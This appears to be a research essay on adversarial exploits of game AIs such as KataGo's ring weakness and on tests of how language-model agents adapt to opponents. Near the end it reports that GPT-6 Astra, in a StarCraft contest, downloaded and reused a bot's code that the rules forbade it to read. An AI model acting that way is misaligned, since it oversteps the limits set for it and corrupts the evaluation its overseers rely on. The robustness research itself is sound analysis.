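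Huang and colleagues conclude that nobody found a strategy that kept beating the agent. That is a better record than AlphaStar's against the cannon rush, and they published a video of ROA-Star scouting and stopping a professional's cannon rush. But the falling win rate is what N0tail predicted for OpenAI Five, though he wanted 50 games rather than 20. The professionals may have been learning to play better against the agent in general, or they may have been partway to finding an exploit.

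*Minimax Exploiter* (2023) also builds on league training and tries to train exploiters with less data. No later StarCraft II agent appears to have played a longer series against professionals trying to find its weaknesses, so ROA-Star's 65 games remain the best evidence of this kind.

### Rings of stones in Go

Go allows a much more thorough search for exploits, because anyone can download a very strong program and play millions of games against it. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

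KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, learned mainly through self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search program uses the network to look ahead. Search is measured in visits per move, roughly the number of positions the program examines. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. It played weaker versions first and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win. A Go game ends when both players pass, and the program's first exploit was to get KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on points under the rules in use. The program won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Its training took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo.

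Wang and colleagues fixed this by forbidding KataGo to pass early, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. They trained a new attacker against the repaired program, and it found a weakness that was much harder to fix:

1. The attacker places a small group of stones in an area that KataGo will surround.
2. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The attacker surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo could still save it by capturing the small group in the middle, which would open up empty points next to the ring.
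4. KataGo plays elsewhere. The attacker fills the last empty point beside the ring and captures all of it.

KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often drops sharply only one move before the capture. A human amateur can see the danger and avoid it. The attacker loses to amateurs, but it won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

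### What each defence achieved

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions where the ring attack was already under way to start a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%. The original attacker gradually stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against a repaired version of KataGo from May 2023, and its win rate recovered to 47% at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

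*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested two later versions of KataGo and two other defences. One defence repeated the cycle of attack and retraining nine times. In each round, the defending program played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself.

The other defence was to use a different kind of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it might fail to recognise that distant stones belong to one ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a transformer, which can compare distant points directly. With enough search, the program played at the level of top professionals.

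The table gives the attackers' win rates, at 4,096 visits for the defender unless it gives another number.

| Defence | Old attack before | Old attack after | Newly trained attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo with practice on rings, December 2023 | 97% | 0% | 65% |
| KataGo with practice on two more attacks, May 2024 | 65% | 3% | 75% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 97% | a few per cent | 59% |
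| Transformer network | 97% | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The drop in the transformer's row is weaker evidence of a working defence than it looks, because the old attacker had trained against KataGo, not the new program. In the other rows, the defence clearly worked against the attack it was meant to stop. But none of the defences stopped an attacker that could train against the repaired program.

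The defences did make attacks less reliable when the defender searched more. At 65,536 visits, the new attackers' win rates fell to 56% against the May 2024 version of KataGo and 42% against the program retrained over nine rounds. By comparison, the original attacker won 72% of 50 games against undefended KataGo at ten million visits. The nine rounds of retraining also made the program somewhat weaker overall. It lost 66% of its games to the KataGo version it had started from, although it was still far better than any human.

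Tseng and colleagues found one attack that did not involve rings. KataGo gave away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating the board stopped it from recapturing properly. This "gift attack" won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 visits. After KataGo's developer added such positions to training, the attack won none of 200 games.

A person would see three weaknesses here: passing early, misjudging rings and giving away two stones. Every attacker in the nine rounds used a ring. The rings differed in size, position and the shape of the stones inside, but someone who knew how to stop one would almost certainly know how to stop them all. The network did not generalize as easily, and each round's attacker found a variant that still worked at least some of the time. The network therefore had to learn many more than three cases separately, and nobody has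 found them all.

Later work has not changed this picture much. Ju, Wu and colleagues mixed convolutional and transformer layers in a network trained on human games. Their 2025 paper, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, reports that this cut the probability of a successful ring attack from 70% to 24%, measured on 24 recorded games. That is a large improvement against a fixed attack, but the other defences had also done well until somebody trained a new attacker.

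KataGo itself gained a transformer network in the summer of 2026. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but gives no results against ring attacks. Go Magic's interview with KataGo's creator, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, still lists circular groups among the things that Go programs struggle with. Tseng and colleagues' result is a reason to doubt that a transformer alone will solve the problem.

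### What Go rules out

AlphaStar's failure to scout partly explains its losses to the cannon rush. KataGo sees every stone on the board, so hidden information can't explain why it loses its ring-shaped groups. A lack of search can't explain it either, because KataGo can examine millions of positions before a single move, whereas OpenAI Five and AlphaStar chose each action directly from the policy.

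Hidden information and limited search may still matter in other games. ROA-Star's gains from opponent modelling suggest that hidden information weakens agents in StarCraft II, and in Go more search lowers the attackers' win rates. But the amount of search needed soon becomes impractical, since at ten million visits one move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer.

Search also relies on the network that makes the mistake. The network guides which moves are searched and evaluates the positions at the end of each line, so if it rates a doomed ring as safe, the search may spend little time on the moves that capture it. The fatal mistake may also come many moves before the capture. In the gift attack, by contrast, the damage follows within a few moves, and the attack's success falls sharply once KataGo searches more than about 1,000 visits.

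Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the common cause. An opponent that misjudges rings in the same way has no reason to attack them, so the mistake rarely loses games during self-play. This fits the view that self-play leaves some strategies unexplored.

It also complicates Czarnecki and colleagues' picture of games as spinning tops, in which circles of strategies that beat one another become rarer among strong players. KataGo beats professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the attacker, so this circle spans nearly the whole range of skill. Practice against a wide range of strong players would not reveal it, because the attacker is otherwise terrible at Go.

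### How much access an attacker needs

A defender of these programs can reply that real opponents don't have the attackers' advantages. Wang and colleagues' attacker could play unlimited games against its own copy of KataGo and check the network's response in any position. The original ring attacker needed about 2,200 GPU-days of computing (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day). The teams that faced OpenAI Five had four days and could only play ordinary games against it.

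This argument is good when applied to finding exploits, but much weaker when applied to using them once someone has found them. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals and enthusiasts used it, yet as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited these weaknesses before. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

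The exploit also works on programs that the attacker never trained against. Without any adjustment, the original attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should win almost no games against them. People adapted better than the attacker did, and used rings to beat both programs and FineArt, whose code and network are not public. An attacker can therefore learn an exploit on a program it has full access to and use it against another without seeing that program's code or network.

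However, these attacks don't always transfer to other programs or to human players. The gift attack won no games against two other programs, even when they searched very little. Pelrine could reproduce it only when KataGo used almost no search. Against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 visits, he needed more than 20 attempts to copy one of the new ring attacks. But he won with another, which used a bigger ring, on his third attempt at 4,096 visits. Training on past attacks had made some variants, but not all, hard for a person to use.

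### A test with a fixed budget

Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds come close to showing whether exploits become harder to find, because the researchers recorded how much compute each attack took. Whenever the attacker won often enough, its opponent searched more, so the last column roughly shows how far the attacker got.

| Round | GPU-days for the defence | GPU-days for the attack | Most visits the attacker faced in training |
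|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

If the experiment had ended after round 8, the weaknesses would have seemed to be running out. But the attacker from round 9 could beat every earlier version of the defender, even at high search, including the versions that had held up well in rounds 5, 6 and 8. Those versions probably had the weakness all along, and the attackers trained against them had got stuck on poorer plans. The declining success of exploiters in StarCraft II could mislead researchers in the same way.

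The amounts of compute used are also hard to compare. Tseng and colleagues deliberately kept rounds 6 to 8 short, changed some settings along the way, and later judged that about 420 GPU-days in round 4 had been unnecessary. Attacks on KataGo's official versions suggest the opposite trend. Adapting an existing ring attack took about 1,155 GPU-days for the May 2023 version, 1,098 for December 2023 and 293 for May 2024, while the win rate at 4,096 visits rose from 47% to 65% and then 75%. But the later attackers had a head start because they were trained from an earlier one that had already beaten a repaired version.

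A cleaner test would keep the attackers' resources the same throughout:

1. Freeze the agent and train five attackers against it separately, each with 1,000 GPU-days and the same access. Start some from earlier exploits and others from scratch.
2. Record how much computing each attacker needs before it wins half of 200 games against the agent at a fixed level of search. If it never does, record a failure.
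3. Retrain the agent against the successful attackers, and check that it still plays ordinary games equally well.
4. Repeat this for at least ten rounds without changing the attackers' training method.
5. After the last round, train one attacker with ten times the budget.

Several attackers are necessary because any one of them can get stuck. If each had a 50% chance of missing an exploit, all five would miss it only about 3% of the time. If there are only a few exploits, finding one should take more effort each round until every attacker fails, including the one with the larger budget. If the effort stays level, retraining is only replacing one weakness with another. If the effort rises but the attacker with the larger budget still succeeds, that would mean the agent had become safer against most opponents but still had a weakness.

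In StarCraft II, people could serve as attackers too. Each round would need new professionals of similar strength, since returning players would bring knowledge of earlier versions. Each would get 50 games and a reward for winning, and the researchers would record how many games each player took to start winning reliably.

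## Can newer agents adapt to an opponent during play?

To adapt the agent in the Go experiments, researchers had to notice the ring attack, arrange new training games and replace the network. A person who loses to a ring attack can be more careful in the next game without anyone's help. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar could not adjust in this way because they carried nothing over from one match to the next. Agents built on language models might do better, since they can read a record of earlier games, and some can write and run code.

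An agent facing a cannon rush could adapt in three ways. It could change its plan within the match, by attacking the half-built cannons as soon as it sees them. It could improve over a series of matches, by remembering the rush and scouting earlier next time. Or it could rewrite its own program between matches, by adding a rule that always sends out an early scout. An agent can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, an agent that adds the scouting rule between matches may then follow it rigidly, even against opponents who never rush.

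### Choosing tactics every five seconds

One way to make a frozen policy more flexible is to let a language model choose the tactics while the policy controls the fighting. Nair and Karim (2026) tested this in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* with a squad of five fighters that shared one frozen policy. The squad fought a single, much tougher opponent for up to two minutes. Every five seconds, a small language model, Mistral 7B, received a summary of the fight and chose one of four tactics (surround, attack, flank or retreat), which the policy took as an extra input.

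Nair and Karim ran 100 fights against each of three scripted opponents, with and without the language model. Some fights ran out of time.

| Opponent | Squad's wins without the language model | With it | Squad's losses without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges the nearest fighter | 8% | 8% | 90% | 84% |
| Keeps its distance | 90% | 93% | 1% | 3% |
| Switches between tactics | 11% | 24% | 29% | 14% |

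The language model hardly adapted, despite the improvement against the switching opponent. It chose "surround" in 83.8% of its 2,430 decisions, and about equally often against all three opponents. Surrounding works well against an opponent that runs away, but it spreads the squad out against one that charges. The model responded to events most clearly when it chose "retreat", which it did only when the fighters were nearly dead.

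Nair and Karim suggest repeating the experiment with the tactic fixed at "surround". If that squad also won 24% of its fights, the language model's decisions would have added nothing. The two squads were also trained separately, and only the second had practised the four tactics, so some of the difference may come from the policies themselves.

The summary gave the model only the opponent's health, the squad's average health, the number of fighters left, the distance to the nearest one and whether the opponent was moving. It didn't include the opponent's past actions, which a person would use to recognise a habit.

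### Hide-and-seek against a learner

Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, gave that record to language models in a much simpler game. In each of 50 rounds, two players choose between two places at the same time. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they don't, and the hider's points are the reverse. Some opponents follow a simple habit, such as repeating a choice that has just won. Others learn how often the player picks each place, or try to predict what such a learner would expect. Because these opponents are programs, the researchers know exactly what each one believes and the probability that it will make each choice.

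When the researchers told GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026, what its opponent believed, it made the better choice in 96.3% of 54 decisions, up from 66.7%. But it was bad at working out the opponent's belief on its own. In a separate test with 216 predictions, its estimates had an average squared error of 0.027, higher than the 0.013 it would have gotten by always guessing 50%.

So GPT-5.4 had more trouble understanding its opponent than deciding how to respond. Huang and colleagues addressed a similar problem in StarCraft II by training a separate network to predict what ROA-Star's opponent was building.

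Training can also produce a model that looks adaptive but has mainly learned one kind of opponent. A language model that Xie and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning averaged 38.3 points a match as seeker against the opponent that repeats winning choices. It scored only 1.0 against the most sophisticated of the standard learning opponents, and lost to GPT-5.4 by 8.6 points as seeker and 17.5 as hider. A player who chose by coin toss would average zero against any opponent, so GPT-5.4 was exploiting this model, either because it detected patterns in the model's choices or because its own usual pattern happened to beat them.

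### Games that come without instructions

By 2023, agents with fixed weights could improve over repeated attempts at a task. DeepMind trained its Adaptive Agent (2023) on a vast range of small tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. The agent had several attempts at each task and kept its memory between them, so training rewarded it for using early attempts to find out what worked. After this meta-learning across attempts, it improved on new tasks within a few attempts. But the tasks mostly involved exploring and using objects, not playing against an opponent looking for the agent's weaknesses.

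The best recent test of learning an unfamiliar game is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 turn-based games from ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded. The player gets no instructions and must discover the controls, the rules and the goal. Each game has several levels, and what the player learns on one level helps on the next. The score depends on how many actions an agent needs compared with people playing for the first time. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score squares the ratio of human actions to agent actions, so an agent that needs twice as many actions gets a quarter of the credit.

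When ARC-AGI-3 launched in 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes one reason. In one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The next level required it to push objects and match shapes. Because its early success had reinforced the teleporting theory, the model held on to it and never recovered.

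ARC Prize's *Results* shows how quickly the scores then rose.

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

Some of the increase comes from better memory between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two set-ups. At its highest reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where the model keeps only the notes it writes, and 98.6% when the software also preserved its earlier reasoning. Even the lower score is far above GPT-5.5's 0.43% in the standard set-up.

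With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that many first-time human players did not finish every level.

These results are strong evidence that a system with frozen weights can pick up a new skill quickly. They also weaken Chollet's comparison of neural networks with lookup tables, at least for the newest models. But ARC Prize points out that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals. A rule therefore stays true once a player has discovered it. A human opponent can switch tricks when one stops working, so what the agent learned in game five may be wrong in game six.

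### Learning from one match to the next

*Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (Guo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) compared people with language-model agents designed to learn from their own games. Both played repeated rounds of Four in a Row, Othello on a six-by-six board, and a game in which the player builds walls to trap a cat.

Each game has a tempting move that is often a mistake. In Othello, for example, beginners like to flip as many discs as possible, which can leave them with few good moves later. Guo and colleagues looked at positions where the tempting move was clearly worse than another move, and measured how often players chose a better one. A player who chooses a better move in 12 of 20 positions scores 60%. This measure can reveal learning before the player starts to win more games.

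People moved fairly steadily away from the tempting moves as they gained experience, while the agents' improvements were erratic and often didn't last. This is a reason for caution about ARC-AGI-3, because an agent may work out the rules of a game without developing good judgement about how to play it. However, Guo and colleagues studied how players learn a game, which is different from learning how a particular opponent plays it.

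*Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) presents a method for adapting to a particular opponent over repeated negotiations. A language model is given the record of all earlier negotiations and plays the part of the opponent to predict the opponent's next move. The model's weights can stay fixed because everything it learns about the opponent is in the record.

This method is weak because it estimates the opponent's average behaviour over all past negotiations, as if the opponent never changed. Suppose an opponent opens with a high price ten times and then switches permanently to a low one. An agent that relied only on the average would need to see eleven low openings before it predicted that a low one was more likely. That is good enough against an opponent whose strategy is fixed, but a person who knew about the delay could exploit it by switching again.

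### Rewriting the program between matches

A language model can also write a separate program to play the game, watch it lose and then change the code. The program plays each match without the model's help, and the model's weights never change. In *CodeClash* (2025), a series of programming tournaments, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it won no rounds against a program written by a human expert. Models often misdiagnosed why they had lost, or changed the code without checking that the change helped.

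A year later, the results were much better. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, built a test called AAArena from 12 past games of a yearly programming contest at Tsinghua University. It includes 1,920 programs that contestants wrote for those games. A language-model agent reads the rules and then has two ways to get feedback:

- It can play 128 test matches against opponents of its choice and study detailed replays.
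- It can submit its program 16 times to play the whole field, and receives a rating, a rank and the result against each opponent.

The agent decides when to play, what to change and when to submit. Its final score is the highest rating any of its versions achieved, so a bad late change can't lower it.

Claude Opus 5.5 reached first place in six of the 12 games. GPT-6 Sol and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 did so in four each, Qwen 3.8 in three, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in two, and LongCat 2.0 in one. Opus used different coding software from the others, which may have contributed to its lead. No model reached first place in the other six games:

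| Game | What players do | Human-written programs | Best rank of any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dorado | Mine gold and develop heroes | 323 | 2 |
| AntWar | Build towers and manage an economy | 114 | 5 |
| AntWar2 | A more complex version of AntWar | 191 | 5 |
| Miracle | Fight with varied units on a hexagonal grid | 253 | 6 |
| Generals | Expand territory and move armies | 197 | 10 |
| LOTA | Fight along lanes to destroy a base | 200 | 15 |

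The worst result was fifteenth place in LOTA, the game most like Dota 2, though that was still rated higher than 93% of the human-written programs.

Like the people who played OpenAI's one-on-one bot in 2017, the language model in AAArena faces opponents that don't change, and it can study them, try out ideas and keep whatever works. Newer agents did this well, at least in the simpler games.

GLM-5.3, for example, climbed the Dorado ranking by repeatedly changing its program. A mine in Dorado yields no more gold with several heroes than with one, so the agent spread its heroes out and tracked when each mine was open. These changes took it to 14th place. It then concentrated its upgrades on two heroes and rose to third. Later experiments with four heroes and with a special ability dropped it to 46th and 43rd, so the agent went back to its best version. It finished second after limiting counterattacks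 to times when the enemy had been attacking for a while.

### What helped, and where progress stopped

Yang and colleagues varied the feedback GLM-5.3 received in three of the games. Practice against only the four highest-ranked opponents led to the lowest rating in all three. Perhaps a program that loses every match badly gives the agent few clues about what to fix.

Detailed replays helped more clearly. With them, GLM-5.3 came first in Pacman and ninth in AntWar, compared with 11th and 22nd when it learned only whether it had won. In Miracle the gap was smaller, with GLM-5.3 coming 15th with detailed replays and 23rd without them. This gap may be chance, because GLM-5.3 came 26th in the main experiment, where it also had detailed replays.

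The same variation weakens another finding about Miracle. An agent that studied replays of other players' matches came 15th, and Yang and colleagues suggest that such replays can help an agent keep improving once its own matches stop helping. But GLM-5.3 had also reached 15th using its own replays. In AntWar, the agent came 19th after studying other players' replays, compared with fifth after studying its own in the main experiment.

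More practice did little to help an agent that had stopped improving. Yang and colleagues tripled the number of matches and submissions in four games where GLM-5.3 had fallen short. It stayed 17th in Generals and 22nd in LOTA, but rose from 26th to 19th in Miracle and from ninth to sixth in AntWar2. In Generals and LOTA, it kept revising its program without finding a better overall strategy.

Models did worst at games with long rulebooks, taking first place in only one of the six games with the longest rules, compared with five of the six with the shortest. They may have misunderstood the rules, or understood them but failed to turn a long plan into working code. The comparison doesn't show which. The games with long rules also had more human-written programs to beat, which may also have contributed.

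The winning programs seem to adapt little during a match. On average, 79% of the decision-making code in the models' best programs consisted of fixed rules and hand-weighted scores. Code for looking ahead, dividing up resources, and drawing conclusions about hidden information and opponents together made up only 8%. So an agent can be good at revising its program between matches and still produce one that the next opponent can study and exploit.

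AAArena would not reveal such an exploit. The agents get feedback from the same programs that determine their final rank, so a high rank doesn't show how well they would play against a new opponent.

### An hour to write a StarCraft bot

StarSkirmish gives language models much stronger opponents and much less time. Each model has one hour to write a program that plays StarCraft: Brood War, the 1998 expansion of StarCraft. During that hour, it can play practice games, read summaries of them and improve its code. In *StarSkirmish Bench*, published in September, McPheeters (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were practically tied for first place among the ten models in the first edition.

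The next edition, *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), came out on 15 October. Each model now used its own company's coding software at the highest available reasoning effort, and its score was its win rate against 13 other programs. GPT-6 Astra came first and GPT-6.1 Sol second. Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 followed with scores between 37 and 39.

The best human-written programs remained far ahead. Astra won about 19 of its 270 games (7%) against the three strongest, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain. An hour is very little time compared with the years some programmers spend on their bots, so this result doesn't show how good a model's program could become.

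Across the nine models, the best predictor of a high score was the number of practice games against the seven strongest opponents. This seems to contradict AAArena, where practising against only the top four gave the worst results, but there one model had to follow a fixed rule, whereas the StarSkirmish models chose their own opponents. The better models may simply have been more willing to play strong opponents and able to learn from losing to them. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 37 while practising almost entirely against weaker programs, so the link isn't strict.

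Bauer reports in *GPT-6 Astra schummelt bei StarCraft-Experiment und kopiert einfach einen bestehenden Bot* that, in a separate contest without the one-hour limit, Astra downloaded Stardust's code, which the rules forbade it to read, and built it into its own program. McPheeters restored an earlier version of Astra's program and let the contest continue. According to La Nación's *Pusieron a un bot de GPT-6 Astra a jugar al StarCraft* (2026), Astra then beat the high-level programs, leaving only one opponent, a human-written bot called Pluto.

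That suggests the hour was a serious limit. But La Nación doesn't report how many games Astra needed or how often it won, so the result can't be compared directly with the 7%. GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 appeared after the October edition, so the published scores may understate what the best models can do.

### Twenty games against the same new strategy

None of these experiments measures how quickly an agent learns to beat a new opponent compared with a person. ARC-AGI-3 compares agents with people, but on games with fixed rules. AAArena has opponents, but its agents revise a program while the human contestants' programs stay as they were. A direct test would compare learning curves, which show how often a player wins in the first game against a new strategy, the second, and so on:

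1. Choose a game that both the agent and the people already play well. Write several opponents, each with a strategy that neither has met. Check that a player who knows the right answer to each strategy usually wins.
2. Recruit 30 people who win as often as the agent does against ordinary opponents. Each plays 20 games in a row against one of the new opponents.
3. Run the agent 30 times for 20 games in each of three conditions: with its memory erased after every game, with its memory kept, and with permission to rewrite its program between games.
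4. Compare the win rates as the series goes on.

The results might look like this:

| Invented results | Games 1 to 5 | Games 16 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 60% |
| Agent, memory erased | 20% | 20% |
| Agent, memory kept | 20% | 40% |
| Agent, free to rewrite its program | 20% | 70% |

This agent would learn over a series of games, since it improves when it keeps its memory, but it improves only half as much as people do. It would overtake them if it could rewrite its program. Each figure is based on 150 games, enough to distinguish 40% from 60% with some confidence, although games by the same player are not fully independent.

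The condition with no memory matters because an agent can win late games just by responding well within each match. The researchers could measure that ability separately by having the opponent switch strategies halfway through some matches. They would then record how long people and the agent took to change their own play, and whether the change helped.

After 20 games, every player should face a second new strategy. A player who has only memorised how to beat the first will start again from about 20%, while one who has become better at studying opponents should improve faster this time. The researchers should also bring back the first strategy at the end, to check that players haven't forgotten how to beat it while learning to beat the second.

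Much of the software needed already exists. Guo and colleagues' games have a shared interface for people and agents, and Yang and colleagues have released the code for AAArena. The main remaining work would be to invent truly new strategies and recruit people who are willing to play against them and lose the first few games.
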